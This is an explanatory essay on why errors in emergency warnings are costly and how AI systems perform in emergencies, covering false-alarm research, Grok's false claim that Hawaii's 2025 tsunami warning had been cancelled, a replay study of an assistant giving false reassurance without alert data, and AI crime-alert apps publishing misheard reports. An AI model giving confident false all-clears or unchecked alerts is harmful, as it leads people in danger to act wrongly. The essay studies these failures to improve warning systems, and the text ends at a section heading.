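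So the objection holds against anyone who assumes that human headlines are faithful to the article, but it doesn't excuse the AI systems. They did worse than careful specialists at the same task, and Apple's and Google's products added their own distortion to any already in the publisher's headline. For ordinary news headlines, a fair comparison would give sub-editors and AI systems the same articles and word limit, then ask readers who saw only the headlines what had happened. Readers of a headline about the burglaries, for instance, could estimate how many there had been.

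## Why errors in warnings cost more than other errors

A reader who takes "Burglaries up 50%" at face value may waste money on an alarm, while one who misreads a warning about the chlorine leak may walk her children through the gas. A warning has to be accurate, like any news story, but it also has to get people to do the right thing within minutes.

### What a warning has to contain

People who receive a warning have to understand it, believe it, realise that it applies to them and decide what to do, all before the danger arrives. Disaster researchers have found that five pieces of information help with this. Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023), in *The Warning Lexicon*, recommend giving them in this order in a message of 360 characters:

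- the source, meaning who is sending the message
- the hazard, and what it can do to people
- the location
- guidance on how people can protect themselves
- the time by which they should act, or when the message expires

American authorities can send an alert of this length to nearly every phone in an area, and nobody has to sign up for it. A fire service with such a system might write this about the leak:

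> Northfield Fire Service: Chlorine gas is leaking from the water works on Mill Lane. Breathing it can damage your lungs. If you are between Mill Lane and the river, GO INDOORS NOW, shut doors and windows and turn off fans. Do not drive to the school, because staff are keeping pupils inside. The next update is at 11.30.

Until 2019, these alerts could have only 90 characters, and many authorities still keep to that limit. "Chlorine leak at Mill Lane water works. Avoid area. Check local media" would fit and be accurate, but someone who lives on Mill Lane could take "avoid area" as an instruction to leave, and go out into the gas.

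Most real alerts have gaps like this. Sutton (2025) reported in her testimony to the US Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, that only 8.5% of the alerts sent to American phones between 2012 and 2022 contained all five elements. Many also used officials' jargon. An "evacuation warning" tells people to get ready to leave and an "evacuation order" tells them to leave now, but a significant share of the people in one study could not match the terms to the actions.

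*The Warning Lexicon* gives officials ready-made wording so they don't have to compose messages under stress. Its developers broke down 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas, merged the duplicates and asked 15 hazard experts to check the results. The list covers 48 hazards, including chemical releases, and 112 protective actions. Communication experts then reviewed the language and removed phrases such as "stay away from sick people", because it could stigmatise some groups and because it's hard to tell who is sick.

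*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared messages built from the lexicon with the kind that authorities send now, for five hazards including a chemical release. People who read the lexicon's version understood the message better, believed it more and felt more able to follow it. That version did better even than conventional messages that contained all five elements. However, none of the participants was in danger, and people tend to overestimate how readily they would act in a real emergency.

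### Five reasons, tested on ordinary news

The argument that errors in warnings are worse than other errors has five premises:

1. The harm can be irreversible.
2. There is little time to check a message or correct it.
3. One message reaches many people.
4. The people affected can't verify it themselves.
5. An error makes people less likely to act on the next warning.

Some ordinary news errors also do permanent harm. A voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date can't vote later, and a man falsely reported to be a murder suspect may never recover his reputation. Many errors in warnings do little damage. If residents are told to stay inside because of a gas leak that never reaches their street, they lose an hour indoors. Irreversible harm from warning errors comes mainly from failing to warn people or from false reassurance, though a false alarm can also kill if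 drivers crash while fleeing.

There is less time to correct an error in a warning than in most news. A newspaper can correct a headline about a burglary the next day, when few readers will have acted on it. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, concludes that in an emergency "'eventually right' is functionally wrong". He notes that a viral post can get half of its engagement in under two hours, which is faster than most fact-checking.

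A warning makes its audience act at once. If it sends 5,000 people down the wrong road, they will block the road for each other and for the fire engines. The number of people reached is a weaker reason, because a wrong headline on a national news site reaches far more people than an alert about one leak.

Few readers can verify a burglary figure, but they lose nothing by waiting until somebody else does. Residents near a chlorine leak have no instrument to measure the gas, and going outside to look for the source would expose them to it. Many people try to check a warning anyway by ringing relatives or watching their neighbours, which researchers call milling. This protects them from false alarms, but in a real emergency it uses up time they need to escape.

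The BBC's research on faulty AI summaries suggests that errors also reduce trust in news organisations. But readers who stop trusting one newspaper can switch to another, whereas people who stop trusting their town's siren usually have no other official one to rely on.

None of the five premises is unique to warnings, and most also hold for a false report about voting on election day, for example. Errors in warnings usually do more harm because all five tend to apply together. Lasting harm would matter less if a correction could arrive in time, and a slow correction would matter less if people could check for themselves. But an official can't use this argument to decide which error to risk, since warning too often and warning too rarely both do harm.

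### When to warn

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this choice. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. Let p be the probability of the danger, C the cost of protective action and L the loss that the action would prevent. A warning costs C whether or not the danger is real, because people act on it either way. Silence costs L if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, so its average cost is p × L. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

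p > C / L

Roulston and Smith estimate that six villagers running up a hill for an hour would cost $60 in lost work, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. On this view, the villagers are partly to blame because they stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

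If C = 1 and L = 100, which may be closer to the ratio for an hour indoors and a serious lung injury, the threshold for warning is 1%. Suppose the fire service faces 100 mornings on which a dangerous leak is 5% likely. Warning every time does 100 units of harm. Staying silent does about 500, because dangerous leaks can be expected on about five of the mornings. The fire service should therefore issue all 100 warnings, even though about 95 of them will be false alarms.

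The threshold depends on what the warning asks people to do. If moving everyone across town costs 20 units and would prevent the same loss, evacuation makes sense only if the probability of that loss is above 20%. At 10%, the fire service should tell residents to close their windows but not to evacuate. The threshold also differs between people. The gas is more dangerous to a child with severe asthma, so her parents should act at a lower probability than their neighbours. For this reason, Roulston and Smith prefer forecasts that state the probability and leave each user to decide.

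Official thresholds can be much higher than 1%. According to *The Warning Lexicon*, the original criteria for phone alerts from FEMA, the American federal emergency agency, required a hazard to be under way or at least 50% likely. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather when Roulston and Smith wrote. If C/L is 0.01, a 50% threshold means giving no warning of a danger that is 40% likely, which saves 1 unit but loses 40 on average.

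A high threshold makes more sense if false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by letting the share of people who respond fall as the threshold falls:

q = tˡ

Here q is the share who respond, t is the threshold and l measures their intolerance of false alarms. If l is 0, everyone always responds and the simple rule holds. If l is 0.2, about 40% respond when the threshold is 1% and 79% when it is 30%. With C/L still at 0.01, and with high and low probabilities equally common in the forecasts, the best threshold is about 30%, which roughly halves the average cost compared with a threshold of 1%.

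The gain shrinks when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, because few people then respond whatever the threshold. Roulston and Smith chose the formula for convenience, and they say the true relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood.

People can also switch phone alerts off. Sutton told Congress that a national survey by the RAND Corporation found the highest opt-out rate in Texas, the state that issues the most alerts about abducted children, often statewide. Nobody has shown that alert fatigue is why Texans opt out. But someone who turns off alerts because of a distant abduction may miss a tornado warning, so even a true alert can reduce the number of people who receive later ones.

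### The same confidence, opposite decisions

Suppose that after the leak, a source tells the editor that a named engineer left a valve open, and the editor thinks this is 90% likely to be true. Waiting a day to confirm a true accusation does readers little harm, say 1 unit, while publishing a false one does 100 units of harm to an innocent man. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, publishing now is better when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 100, which means when p is above about 99%. At 90% she should wait, although she should have published a warning about the gas long before she was that sure of it.

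| Message | Cost if it is wrong | Cost of holding back if it is right | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gas may be leaking, go indoors" | An hour indoors (1) | Injuries (100) | 1% that gas is leaking |
| "This engineer left the valve open" | Harm to an innocent man (100) | Readers learn a day later (1) | 99% that he did |
| "There is no danger" | Injuries (100) | Another hour indoors (1) | 99% that no gas is leaking |

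Telling people they are safe therefore needs as much certainty as accusing somebody, though it can feel cautious. According to Beaty, for example, Grok wrongly told users in July 2025 that authorities had cancelled tsunami alerts around the Pacific.

No single level of caution suits all three messages. An AI assistant that made a statement only when it was 95% sure would get all three wrong. It would not warn of a leak that was 60% likely, but it would name the engineer and tell parents that the school was safe when it was only 96% sure of each. Raising the threshold would protect the engineer but delay the warning further.

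These costs are invented, and nobody can precisely compare the harm of lung injuries with that of a ruined reputation. But the contrast doesn't depend on exact figures. If the larger cost were 10 units instead of 100, the warning would still need only about 10% confidence and the accusation about 91%.

Stating uncertainty helps much more with warnings than with accusations. People who read "Firefighters are investigating a possible gas leak, so stay indoors until they know more" get most of the benefit of a firm warning. But publishing "Police are investigating whether this engineer left a valve open" does much of the harm of a firm accusation, even if every word is accurate.

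### Do false alarms stop people from responding?

The best-known evidence comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. After controlling for other factors, it found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher.

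This evidence concerns the outcome that matters most, but it doesn't show that the victims had ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households in the affected county within a few weeks of each of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. In 804 interviews, people from counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimate implies that raising the ratio by ten percentage points cuts the odds of acting by about 18%. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, that share would fall to about 66%.

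People didn't seem to notice the false alarms that were apparently affecting them. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale up to 10, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of the counties. The official ratio also didn't predict people's ratings once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the 804 interviews compare only a handful of places. The response rate was 11%, and almost a third of those who answered were over 65.

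Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on online surveys of 4,162 residents of 12 south-eastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People guessed that 39% of warnings were false, while the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, and 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time.

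The conflict can't be explained by Lim and colleagues' sample size alone. Their margins of error imply that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate would lower the odds of acting by 6% at most, a third of the effect that Trainor and colleagues found. But Lim and colleagues asked about past behaviour, which people may misremember, and what people say they'll do after a false alarm is weak evidence of what they will do. False alarms were also so common in the counties studied that the results are little guide to places where most warnings come true.

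Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are in doubt to issue the warning. That seems right for a single decision even if Trainor's estimate is correct, because a slightly weaker response to later warnings does less harm than giving people no warning of a real tornado. It is less certain as a general policy, because Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice had effects of about the same size on casualties, so forecasters would gain nothing by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice. As the National Weather Service worked to reduce false alarms instead, the average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

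Missed dangers also change behaviour. The magazine Nautilus describes an online experiment in which participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection against extreme weather. People spent less on protection when the forecasts often gave false alarms than when they were accurate. They spent more when the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, whatever the forecast, because they had stopped trusting predictions of a safe season.

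### Carnation and Hawaii

A false tornado warning usually follows a real storm, so people can see why forecasters issued it. In Carnation, Washington, which lies below a 200-foot dam, the false alarms happened when there was no danger. Nautilus reports that in July 2020 a crew working on the town's warning system set it off by accident. Sirens sounded, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents believed they had an hour at most before a 30-foot wave arrived. Cars jammed the road out of town, and a stuck horse trailer blocked another road. The siren went on for more than 40 minutes.

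It was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die that morning, told the magazine she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew this was probably the wrong decision. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground and found nobody else was coming. But the town's senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared.

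One town's experience can't settle the dispute about tornadoes, and Lim told Nautilus that a tornado warning may be a poor comparison for a dam failure. But Carnation's experience fits the distinction that *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) draws between a single false alarm and repeated ones. Mackie writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. Carnation's residents learned the cause of the first alarm, but an explanation presumably helps less when the same siren keeps failing.

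Like Carnation's siren, the most famous false alert of recent years involved no AI. At 8.08 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed an official alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with an instruction to take shelter immediately and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A local agency had sent it by mistake, and the government took 38 minutes to send a second alert withdrawing it. The text of the first alert included a hazard, a place and an instruction, but not the sender's name.

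Some people called relatives to say goodbye. Others listened for air-raid sirens, heard none and began to doubt the alert. Those who went online usually learned sooner that it was false, in some cases from posts by Tulsi Gabbard, a Hawaii congresswoman. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

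In both places, the people who had accidentally set off the alarm took about 40 minutes to end it. A false all-clear could take as long to correct. If the dam above Carnation had failed and someone had told the town that the siren was a false alarm, a correction 40 minutes later would have left residents 20 minutes to escape. A passing driver who had seen a Facebook post was the first to tell Becker that she was safe. He was right, but she could not know that until a sheriff confirmed it.

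## How AI systems perform in emergencies

Seven years after the false missile alert, Hawaii received a genuine tsunami warning, and an AI chatbot told people that it was over.

### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

At 1.25 pm Hawaii time, the largest earthquake since 2011 struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Hawaii had almost six hours before the first wave could arrive. The table shows the main messages to emergency managers from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), the federal office that warns the islands.

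| Hawaii time | Message |
|---|---|
| 1.33 pm | Tsunami watch; the first wave could arrive at 7.17 pm |
| 2.43 pm | Tsunami warning for every island; take urgent action |
| 3.51 pm | Warning continues; a deep-ocean gauge has recorded a 3-foot wave |
| 8.00 pm | Warning continues; waves are now reaching Hawaii |
| 9.27 pm | Warning continues; the sea at Kahului, on Maui, has risen 5.7 feet above normal |
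| 10.38 pm | Advisory replaces the warning |

Grok, X's chatbot, told some users that Hawaii was safe and that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3.23 pm "after data showed no significant waves", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a story from the San Francisco news site SFGATE. The centre had not cancelled the warning. At 3.51 pm it confirmed the warning and reported the deep-ocean wave, adding that waves near the coast are generally much larger.

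Grok also wrote that no impacts had occurred. That was true at 3.23 pm, but only because the first wave was still nearly four hours away.

Four minutes after posting the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Which answer people got was a matter of luck, as with Grok's conflicting answers about war footage. An accuracy test would score these two answers at 50%, but only the false one was dangerous. The exact time it gave probably made it more convincing, because it looks like a detail from an official bulletin. X didn't respond to SFGATE, so the cause of the error is unknown.

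People online also saw AI-generated videos of disasters that hadn't happened. Beaty describes videos of huge waves engulfing coastlines, some apparently filmed through aeroplane windows. Many got millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond.

Users complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, made similar errors about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who called the text "dangerously wrong", had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear, so an ordinary search might not have shown it. A handful of complaints also isn't enough to establish how common the errors were. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert for the tsunami. The alert is a good remedy, because copying an official warning straight onto the page avoids the errors a model could make in summarising it.

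The tsunami did no major damage. Steven Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued on the news site Civil Beat that "misaligned emergency communication" had overwhelmed the islands, rather than big waves (Businger, 2025). Even if officials did warn too strongly, Grok's answer was still bad, because nobody could have known at 3.23 pm how high the water would rise in Maui that evening, and telling people they are safe requires near certainty.

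### 117 weather cases, replayed

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) set out to measure how often assistants give false reassurance, which can't be determined from one evening in Hawaii. The study followed an incident in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. An assistant that could see only the season and the current weather said that no alerts were active, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

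Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built Stormwise, a program that gives voice assistants advice about severe weather. It looks up the user's location, fetches the current weather and any official alerts, and passes them to a language model, which in this test was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model must fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", steps to take and its reasoning. It receives an alert's headline, severity, urgency and area, but not the full text or the official instructions.

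Over four days in October 2026, Fadurudeen logged alerts and weather at 67 locations and saved 117 cases that he could replay. In 69 of them an official alert was active, and 32 were American locations with no alert. The other 16 were outside the United States, where the Weather Service issues no alerts. He ran every case in five ways:

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm on a quiet day |
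|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with Stormwise's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, with neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| No alerts, with neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| No alerts, with an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Only the question "What should I do to prepare?" and a place | 0 of 69 | – |

The zero in the last row means little, because the model replied to all 69 of those questions by asking what the user was preparing for. In the other tests without alerts, it described conditions as calm or said there was no immediate threat. Unlike the Tucson assistant, it never said outright that no alert existed.

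The same model understated the risk on dangerous days and overstated it on quiet ones. Without alerts, it had little information beyond the current weather, and a river can flood under a clear sky, so it could not reliably tell the two kinds of day apart.

Supplying the alerts ended the false reassurance, whatever the instructions, but not the false alarms, because a model must also be told what to do when the list of alerts is empty. Stormwise's full instructions include a sentence telling the model to say plainly and briefly that there are no alerts, and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added that sentence to the neutral instructions, false alarms fell from 28 of 32 cases to 10. But removing it from the full instructions raised false alarms only from zero to one, so something else in those instructions was also preventing them.

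The 87.5% false alarm rate is less serious than it sounds, because the model rated 27 of the 28 false alarms "minor" and one "moderate". Without alerts, it rated 15 of the 32 quiet cases "moderate". A single minor concern is little trouble to the user, but users will soon stop paying attention to an assistant that raises one almost every day.

### Why telling the model to admit its blindness didn't help

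A developer who can't supply alerts can instead instruct the model to say that it can't see them. Fadurudeen did this and also told the model to direct users to official sources, but only 12 of its 69 answers mentioned the limitation. The form the model had to complete may be part of the reason, since it had fields for a main concern and a severity but none for "I could not check".

The instruction may not have made things worse either. The difference between 38% and 45% is small enough to be chance.

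Fadurudeen's earlier measurements had suggested that the instruction worked well. In a pilot with 16 cases, he found no false reassurance when he used it. Later, a program that searched the answers for telltale phrases put the rate at 6% with the instruction and 22% without it. He then read all 342 answers to the alert cases himself, with the labels hidden, and found 57 false reassurances, only four of which the program had detected.

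Fadurudeen's own ratings of the answers also leave some doubt. He first judged that 6 of the 66 answers from the full system gave false reassurance. He then wrote more detailed categories, under which none of the six counted, because each had named the hazard and either played it down or dealt with it properly. He discloses this and applied the new categories to every answer. But a resident whose assistant plays down a flood warning may be no safer than one told there is no danger. If answers that played down the alert or addressed the wrong hazard also count as failures, the full system failed in 7 of 66 cases, and the model with alerts and neutral instructions failed in 3 of 69. Without alerts, the model failed in 52 of 69. Supplying alerts therefore still helps under this stricter standard, but the score is no longer perfect.

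Fadurudeen was the only rater, and he had built the system and entered it in a competition with prize money, so a second rater would make the result more convincing. Even if all his ratings were correct, zero failures in 66 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.5%. He did not score the quality of the advice.

The cases also leave out the worst dangers. None of the alerts was in the Weather Service's "extreme" category, and almost none were for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or wildfires. The computer that logged the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. These warnings give people the least time to check an answer.

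### Test warnings and missing answers

An earlier version of Fadurudeen's collection included ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. The Weather Service regularly broadcasts test messages to check its equipment and marks their status as "Test", but Stormwise did not read the status. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's answers mentioned that the alert was a test. He removed the test messages from the study, but the version of Stormwise he studied could still present one to a user as real.

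The fault here is in the data that reaches the model. A line of ordinary code that discards any alert whose status isn't "Actual" would fix this every time, while a better model would be an unreliable fix.

Four of the 117 requests to the full system returned nothing, three of them during real alerts. This is probably because Fadurudeen had limited the length of the model's answers, and the most complicated cases needed almost all of the allowed length. A system with this flaw is most likely to fail when people need to be warned about the most things.

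Someone in danger may also speak a question instead of typing it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) tested whether this changes the advice. The researchers wrote 40 questions as if from people who had just received an emergency alert, such as a pregnant woman or an elderly person with dementia, and gave each to three open-weight models as text and as a recording. None of the models was reliably consistent between the two. In one example, a typed question got detailed steps and the same question spoken got a generic reply. The recordings were clean and came from one member of the team, so the models might do worse with a frightened caller beside a noisy road. The study also did not test the models behind the most popular assistants.

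### Letting AI write the warning

Emergency agencies can also use AI to write warnings. The best argument for this is that many existing warnings are poor. Fewer than one in ten of the phone alerts that Sutton studied contained all five elements that people need. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give a simulated example about an ammonia leak from a derailed train. It orders "all persons in ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately", and defines the zone partly as "sectors 7A & 7B". Few residents would know that SIP means "shelter in place", or stay indoors, and fewer still would know which sector they live in. A language model can turn such a message into plain English in seconds and check whether it names a place, a danger and an action.

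Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts think its use is probably already widespread in state and local disaster departments.

Bittle's article also describes how using AI in an emergency can go wrong. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted people to take the local risk seriously. He asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast, and published the inaccurate result. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The manager had needed help with presentation, but the chatbot also supplied the meteorology, producing a graphic that looked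 like a forecast but wasn't based on one.

The remedy is to give the model the facts and let it choose only the words. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *CrisiText*. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke descriptions of real disasters and attacks from two American databases into sequences of events. It then wrote a warning for each event, following official advice on what people should do and research on how to word warnings. This produced about 100,000 messages for nearly 18,000 emergencies of 13 types, from avalanches to armed attacks. The model also wrote three deliberately flawed versions of each message, with an alarmist tone, bad advice or both, to train and test other systems.

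Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five of them and made small edits to another 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". An error rate of 0.5% is impressive for such a cheap model. But an emergency in the dataset has about six messages, so if errors are independent, around 3% of emergencies would include at least one message with wrong advice.

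The task was also easier than real warning work because the model received the complete list of events before it wrote the first message. An official responding to a chlorine leak at 10.55 doesn't know that the wind will change at noon. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to check factual accuracy or the harm that a misleading warning could do. They also had to invent the earthquake events, because most of the earthquake alerts in the official archive were tests.

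### Knowing the danger but not what to do

The most useful CrisiText experiment tests a model on a type of emergency it was not trained on. Gonella and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, on two of three types (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and had it write warnings for the third. They then scored the overlap in wording between its messages and the good ones in the dataset, from 0 to 1.

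| Part of the message | Without official instructions | With official instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the danger | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Advice on what to do | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Llama described an unfamiliar danger about as well with or without the official instructions, because the facts were in the list of events. Its advice was much further from the reference, and the instructions increased the word overlap only slightly. Overlap is a crude measure, though, since two good versions of the same advice might share as few words as "go indoors" and "stay outside". An AI judge found a bigger difference, preferring the messages written with the instructions in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. The tornado figure is probably lower because Llama's original training had already covered more of that advice.

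A plausible guess does the most harm when it is safety advice. Going indoors is right for a chlorine leak but may be fatal in a wildfire, so a model that writes fluently about any hazard must still give the correct instruction for the specific hazard it is covering.

Gonella and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair badly written warnings. After special training, it improved all three kinds of flawed message. Without that training, its edits made messages with a bad tone or bad advice less similar to the good versions. An agency that asks a general chatbot to improve a draft could therefore end up with a worse draft, although the larger chatbots of 2026 are far more capable than this model.

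### Warnings in other languages

AI translation can reach people whom human-written warnings have mostly missed. Almost 69 million US residents speak a language other than English at home, according to Yoksoulian (2026) of the University of Illinois. Many of them also understand English, so fewer than 69 million need a translation. But GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor, notes that phone alerts come only in English and Spanish, and that television and radio alerts are usually in English alone.

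In late 2023, the National Weather Service replaced manual translation, which it called labour-intensive and unsustainable, with a service from the AI company Lilt. According to OPB (2025), a public broadcaster in Oregon, the service eventually covered Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The contract lapsed in the spring of 2025, and the translations stopped.

The translations resumed on 28 April, about three weeks later. During the gap, flash floods hit parts of Louisiana, the environmental news site Grist reported. The fault was missing data, not mistranslation. When no warning appeared in Vietnamese, readers had no way to tell whether there was no danger or the warning had not been translated.

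GAO found in January 2026 that AI-translated forecasts and warnings in five languages were still not available nationwide, and that the Weather Service had no plan setting out goals and the resources it needed. GAO recommended that the service write one.

The quality of the translations matters as much as their reach. English speakers already confuse an "evacuation warning" with an "evacuation order", and a translation that used one word for both would remove the distinction. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) describes two safeguards: every translation automatically gets a second check, and staff can choose between regional variants of a word. The second safeguard addresses a real weakness. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports that a University of Texas at Austin team developing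 a multilingual emergency chatbot for the city found that AI struggled with regional variation and with words that have no English equivalent.

### Whether people trust AI alerts

The Texas team also tested how people react to AI-written messages. In February 2025, when a freeze was likely, it ran Facebook ads about preparing for emergencies, some written by people and some by AI. The AI versions caused more concern, and the human versions made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, thinks concern may be more useful, since people who feel safe may not prepare.

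Viewers also often found the AI-written messages more credible. If they didn't know which messages AI had written, this result reflects the writing rather than trust in machines. More concern is helpful only when there is a danger, and Stormwise with neutral instructions also produced more concern on days when no official alert was in force.

In surveys in the United States and Britain, Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* found that people trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI, especially if the message stressed that a person had overseen it. Communication professionals were more wary. The most frequent AI users among them reported more worry about its risks, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

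Neither study shows how people respond after an AI-written warning turns out to be wrong. The research on false alarms is only a rough guide, because residents may forgive a forecaster for a storm that changed course but not a chatbot that invented a shelter's address. They may also believe the chatbot's error for longer. Casey Fiesler, who researches AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, says in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* that people often assume machines are more accurate than humans.

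### Alerts made from police radio

Some apps transcribe emergency radio and use AI to write alerts for people nearby. One of them, Citizen, published AI-written alerts before anyone had reviewed them, according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*, an August 2025 report based on three sources. One source said speed was the priority. In one alert, a "motor vehicle accident" became a "murder vehicle accident". Others revealed people's names and number plates. Staff corrected the alerts and added context only after users had received them.

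A rival app, CrimeRadar, has made similar mistakes. In Bend, Oregon, it misheard "Shop with a Cop" and reported that someone had shot a police officer. Shop with a Cop is a charity event at which officers and volunteers take young children to buy toys, according to Futurism. In April 2026, police in Orange, Massachusetts, sent a car to the town hall to check whether someone was there. The app misheard the person's name as "shooter", according to the Athol Daily News, and somebody posted the app's report of a "shooter at Town Hall" on social media. A neighbouring police force rang to ask about the supposed attack.

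The obvious fault in these cases is mishearing. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the newspaper that developers have much less recorded speech than text to train on, and even less from emergency radio, which uses codes and has poor sound. She expects the technology to improve.

But more accurate speech recognition would not have prevented every error. In December 2025, CrimeRadar falsely reported that someone had shot a teenager in the centre of Columbia, Missouri. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) quotes the police chief, who said the app had attributed the shooting to radio traffic from three other counties. The alert also mentioned a "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist in Missouri, though Ste. Genevieve County does. Checking the alert against a list of the state's counties would have been enough to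 raise doubts about it.

A more basic problem is that police radio is full of unverified claims. Officers sent to a possible shooting are going to find out whether one took place. An alert that presented a perfect transcript of that call as news would still be no better verified than the parent's post about a smell near the school. CrimeRadar tells users who open an alert that it is not an official report and that they should verify it, but people who see only a screenshot on Facebook may miss this advice. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News that residents who do call to check the app can tie up staff who should be answering emergency calls.

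CrimeRadar says AI systems screen its reports and that it sends particularly sensitive ones, such as those involving children, to a person. The false report of a gunman in Orange did not meet its criteria for high-stakes incidents. A report of a gunman is about as serious as a local alert can be, so the criteria evidently need to be improved.

The app is sometimes right. In July 2026, it gave a broadly accurate account of a man with a bread knife in a Greenfield shop, though it put the time at 6.32 pm instead of 9.32 pm. The software may have used Californian time, which would explain the three-hour gap. Many users' reviews are enthusiastic, and Haas suspects that such apps appeal to people who don't trust officials to tell them what is happening.

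### An earthquake from 1925

Automatic alerts were going wrong long before language models. The Los Angeles Times program Quakebot writes short articles from the US Geological Survey's earthquake alerts. In June 2017, it reported a major earthquake off the coast of California that had happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the recorded location of that earthquake, near Santa Barbara, and the Geological Survey's software treated their update as a new event and sent out an alert.

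The error came from stale data, but several checks could have caught it. The earthquake never appeared on the Geological Survey's website. WSVN, a Florida television station, pointed out that millions of people would have felt one of that size. The agency's automated emails also include a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them.

Unlike Citizen, the newspaper had a human check. It told iMediaEthics (2017), a website about journalism ethics, that an editor reviews every Quakebot article before publication, and that the Geological Survey is the articles' only source. An editor who sees only the alert and an article written from it will find that they agree, even if the alert is wrong. In this case, the date in the alert was a clue to the error. According to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, the alert dated the earthquake 29 June 2025, which was then eight years in the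 future.

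## Human review and responsibility for what is published

An editor approved Quakebot's report of the 1925 earthquake before the Los Angeles Times published it, and many newsrooms now promise a similar check on anything that AI has helped to write. The Wall Street Journal says a journalist reviews such work before publication, and the Danish newspaper Politiken says its procedures always require human approval. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list of AI failures, quotes both promises. Politiken is on the list because it printed an AI-written fact box that nobody had checked, which contained errors about an author's books and prizes.

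The argument for relying on an editor's check is that any mistake a model makes is in the draft, where an editor can see it, and she looks for mistakes because she knows models make them. Checking a draft also takes less time than writing one, so the newsroom saves money without becoming less accurate. If all of that is true, the model's own error rate hardly matters to readers.

### How many errors get through

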